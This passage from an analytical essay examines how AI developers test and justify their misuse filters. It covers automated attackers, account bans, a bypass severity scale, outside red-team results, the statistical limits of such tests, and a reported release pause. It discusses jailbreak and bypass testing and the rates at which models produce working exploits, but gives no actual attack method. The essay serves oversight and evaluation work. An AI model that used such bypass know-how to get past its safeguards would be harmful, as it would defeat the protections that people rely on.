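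In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the protected model, learns which ones the filters blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An attack succeeds only if it achieves a concrete goal in a simulated computer system. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. A test like this is more informative than a fixed list of prompts, though a determined group could make far more than 400 calls.

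### What banning accounts can do

Closing an account after repeated blocks limits the number of tries, much as a phone requires the PIN after several failed fingerprints. If a company closed accounts after three blocks in a day, and the filters had blocked every failed attempt, the successful tester's 3,400 attempts would have used up more than 1,100 accounts. Testers in a bounty programme presumably keep their access after a block, so the published rates leave out this protection.

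The rule would rarely affect an ordinary user. Someone who sends 50 messages a day and has 0.05% of them blocked would reach three blocks on about three days in a million. With 10 million such users, the company would still wrongly close about 26 accounts a day. A security professional who sent the same number of messages but had 5% of them blocked would reach the limit on almost half of days. Companies therefore need people to review accounts, or a way to verify professionals in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos.

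Bans also work only if new accounts are hard to get. An attacker who can open 1,100 accounts cheaply, or buy stolen ones, loses little from each ban. And a ban comes too late if the attacker has already learned elsewhere a method that works the first time.

After that, the damage depends on how quickly the developer finds and blocks the method. In June 2026, one such method prompted US export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. If the method still worked 1% of the time and attempts were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so even a known method may require account limits. The 99% figure also doesn't predict how well the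 filter will block the next method.

Developers also have to check whether a reported bypass is real. Kovacs reports for SecurityWeek that when a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that the model had not produced some of the outputs. The others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content. Such a review can find only misuse that the reviewers recognise, but it provides evidence from real use that a laboratory test cannot.

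### How developers justify a release

Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5.1 is partly that no known bypass is easy, broad and very harmful. It grades bypasses from 0 to 4 on a draft scale with four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily attackers could find it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic has found no level 4 bypass of Fable 5.1, though it expects its filters to be imperfect.

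The scale measures harm relative to what attackers can already do. In Anthropic's example, a bypass leads a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same bypass would score zero. This is a better measure of risk than a count of forbidden answers, and it explains why Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with its weaker fallback, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the filters triggered consistently, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that releasing Fable 5.1 adds no hacking capability beyond that of Opus 4.8, as long as the filters work.

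Outside testers provide further evidence:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that could serve as a weapon |
| Gray Swan (automated attacker) | 100 harmful and 100 ambiguous questions | Useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the ambiguous ones |

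In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers ended up with a working exploit, but Anthropic attributes the critical steps to a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that such models could have achieved similar results unaided.

These tests are too small to reveal rare bypasses. If serious bypasses occurred once in 198,000 requests, as in the weapons test, a test of 13,200 requests would find none about 94% of the time. Gray Swan's attacker got no useful answers to 100 harmful questions, which supports an upper limit of about 3% on the share of such questions it can get answered. Anthropic's filters also caught every harmful example in its own cybersecurity test set, but this is weak evidence about phrasings that the set doesn't contain.

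Developers state some thresholds in advance, but these concern what the model can do. Anthropic has one level for models that could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and another for models that could replace rare experts. It has a similar pair of levels for hacking. Crossing a level calls for stronger safeguards, but there is no number for how strong they must be. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It says that safeguards for such a model must "robustly prevent" malicious use.

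Even assigning a model to a capability level involves judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the newest model remains below Anthropic's higher biology level, but asks what test result would have put it above. He thinks the company collects a lot of data and then decides by intuition, though he considers most of these decisions good.

A numerical limit would have to specify how many attackers may succeed within a given time. For example, a company could require that no more than one in 100 skilled people can find a serious bypass within 100 hours. To show this by the earlier rule for tests without a failure, it would need about 300 such people to try for 100 hours each and fail. Those 30,000 hours are about 17 times the effort behind Cunningham and colleagues' final result. A large AI company could pay for this, but it would have to repeat at least part of the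 test whenever the filter or the model changed.

### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. It will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

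Amodei also delayed the training of the next model by at least six weeks. This separate decision was intended to improve security and the model's own behaviour, and no particular incident prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

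When it released Fable 5, Anthropic called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The pause doesn't have to contradict that, because the tolerable false-acceptance rate falls as models become more dangerous, so a filter that was adequate for one model may be inadequate for the next. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 88% of trials, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 98%. If a successful misuse of the next model would do ten times as much harm, its filters would have to let through a tenth as many dangerous requests to keep the expected harm the same.

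The reported condition for ending the pause is an improvement with no specified rate, so outsiders will find it hard to judge when Anthropic has met it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already asked in September whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the pause came as the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies, and that its share price rose on the news. A sceptic could conclude that the pause did the company little harm.

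Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers' choices can make the risk very small, though never zero, and that careful companies push others to follow. Holding back a product because its filters need work is such a choice, and few of the other developers discussed here have publicly done as much. But Anthropic still sets the condition for release and decides whether it has met it.

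Amodei also wants laws that would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and block the release of highly capable models whose safeguards have not improved to match. A regulator would then need to measure that improvement. The number of attempts per bypass would be a poor measure, since a company could raise the number by hiring less skilled testers. The time independent experts need to find a bypass would be harder to manipulate, provided the regulator chose the experts.
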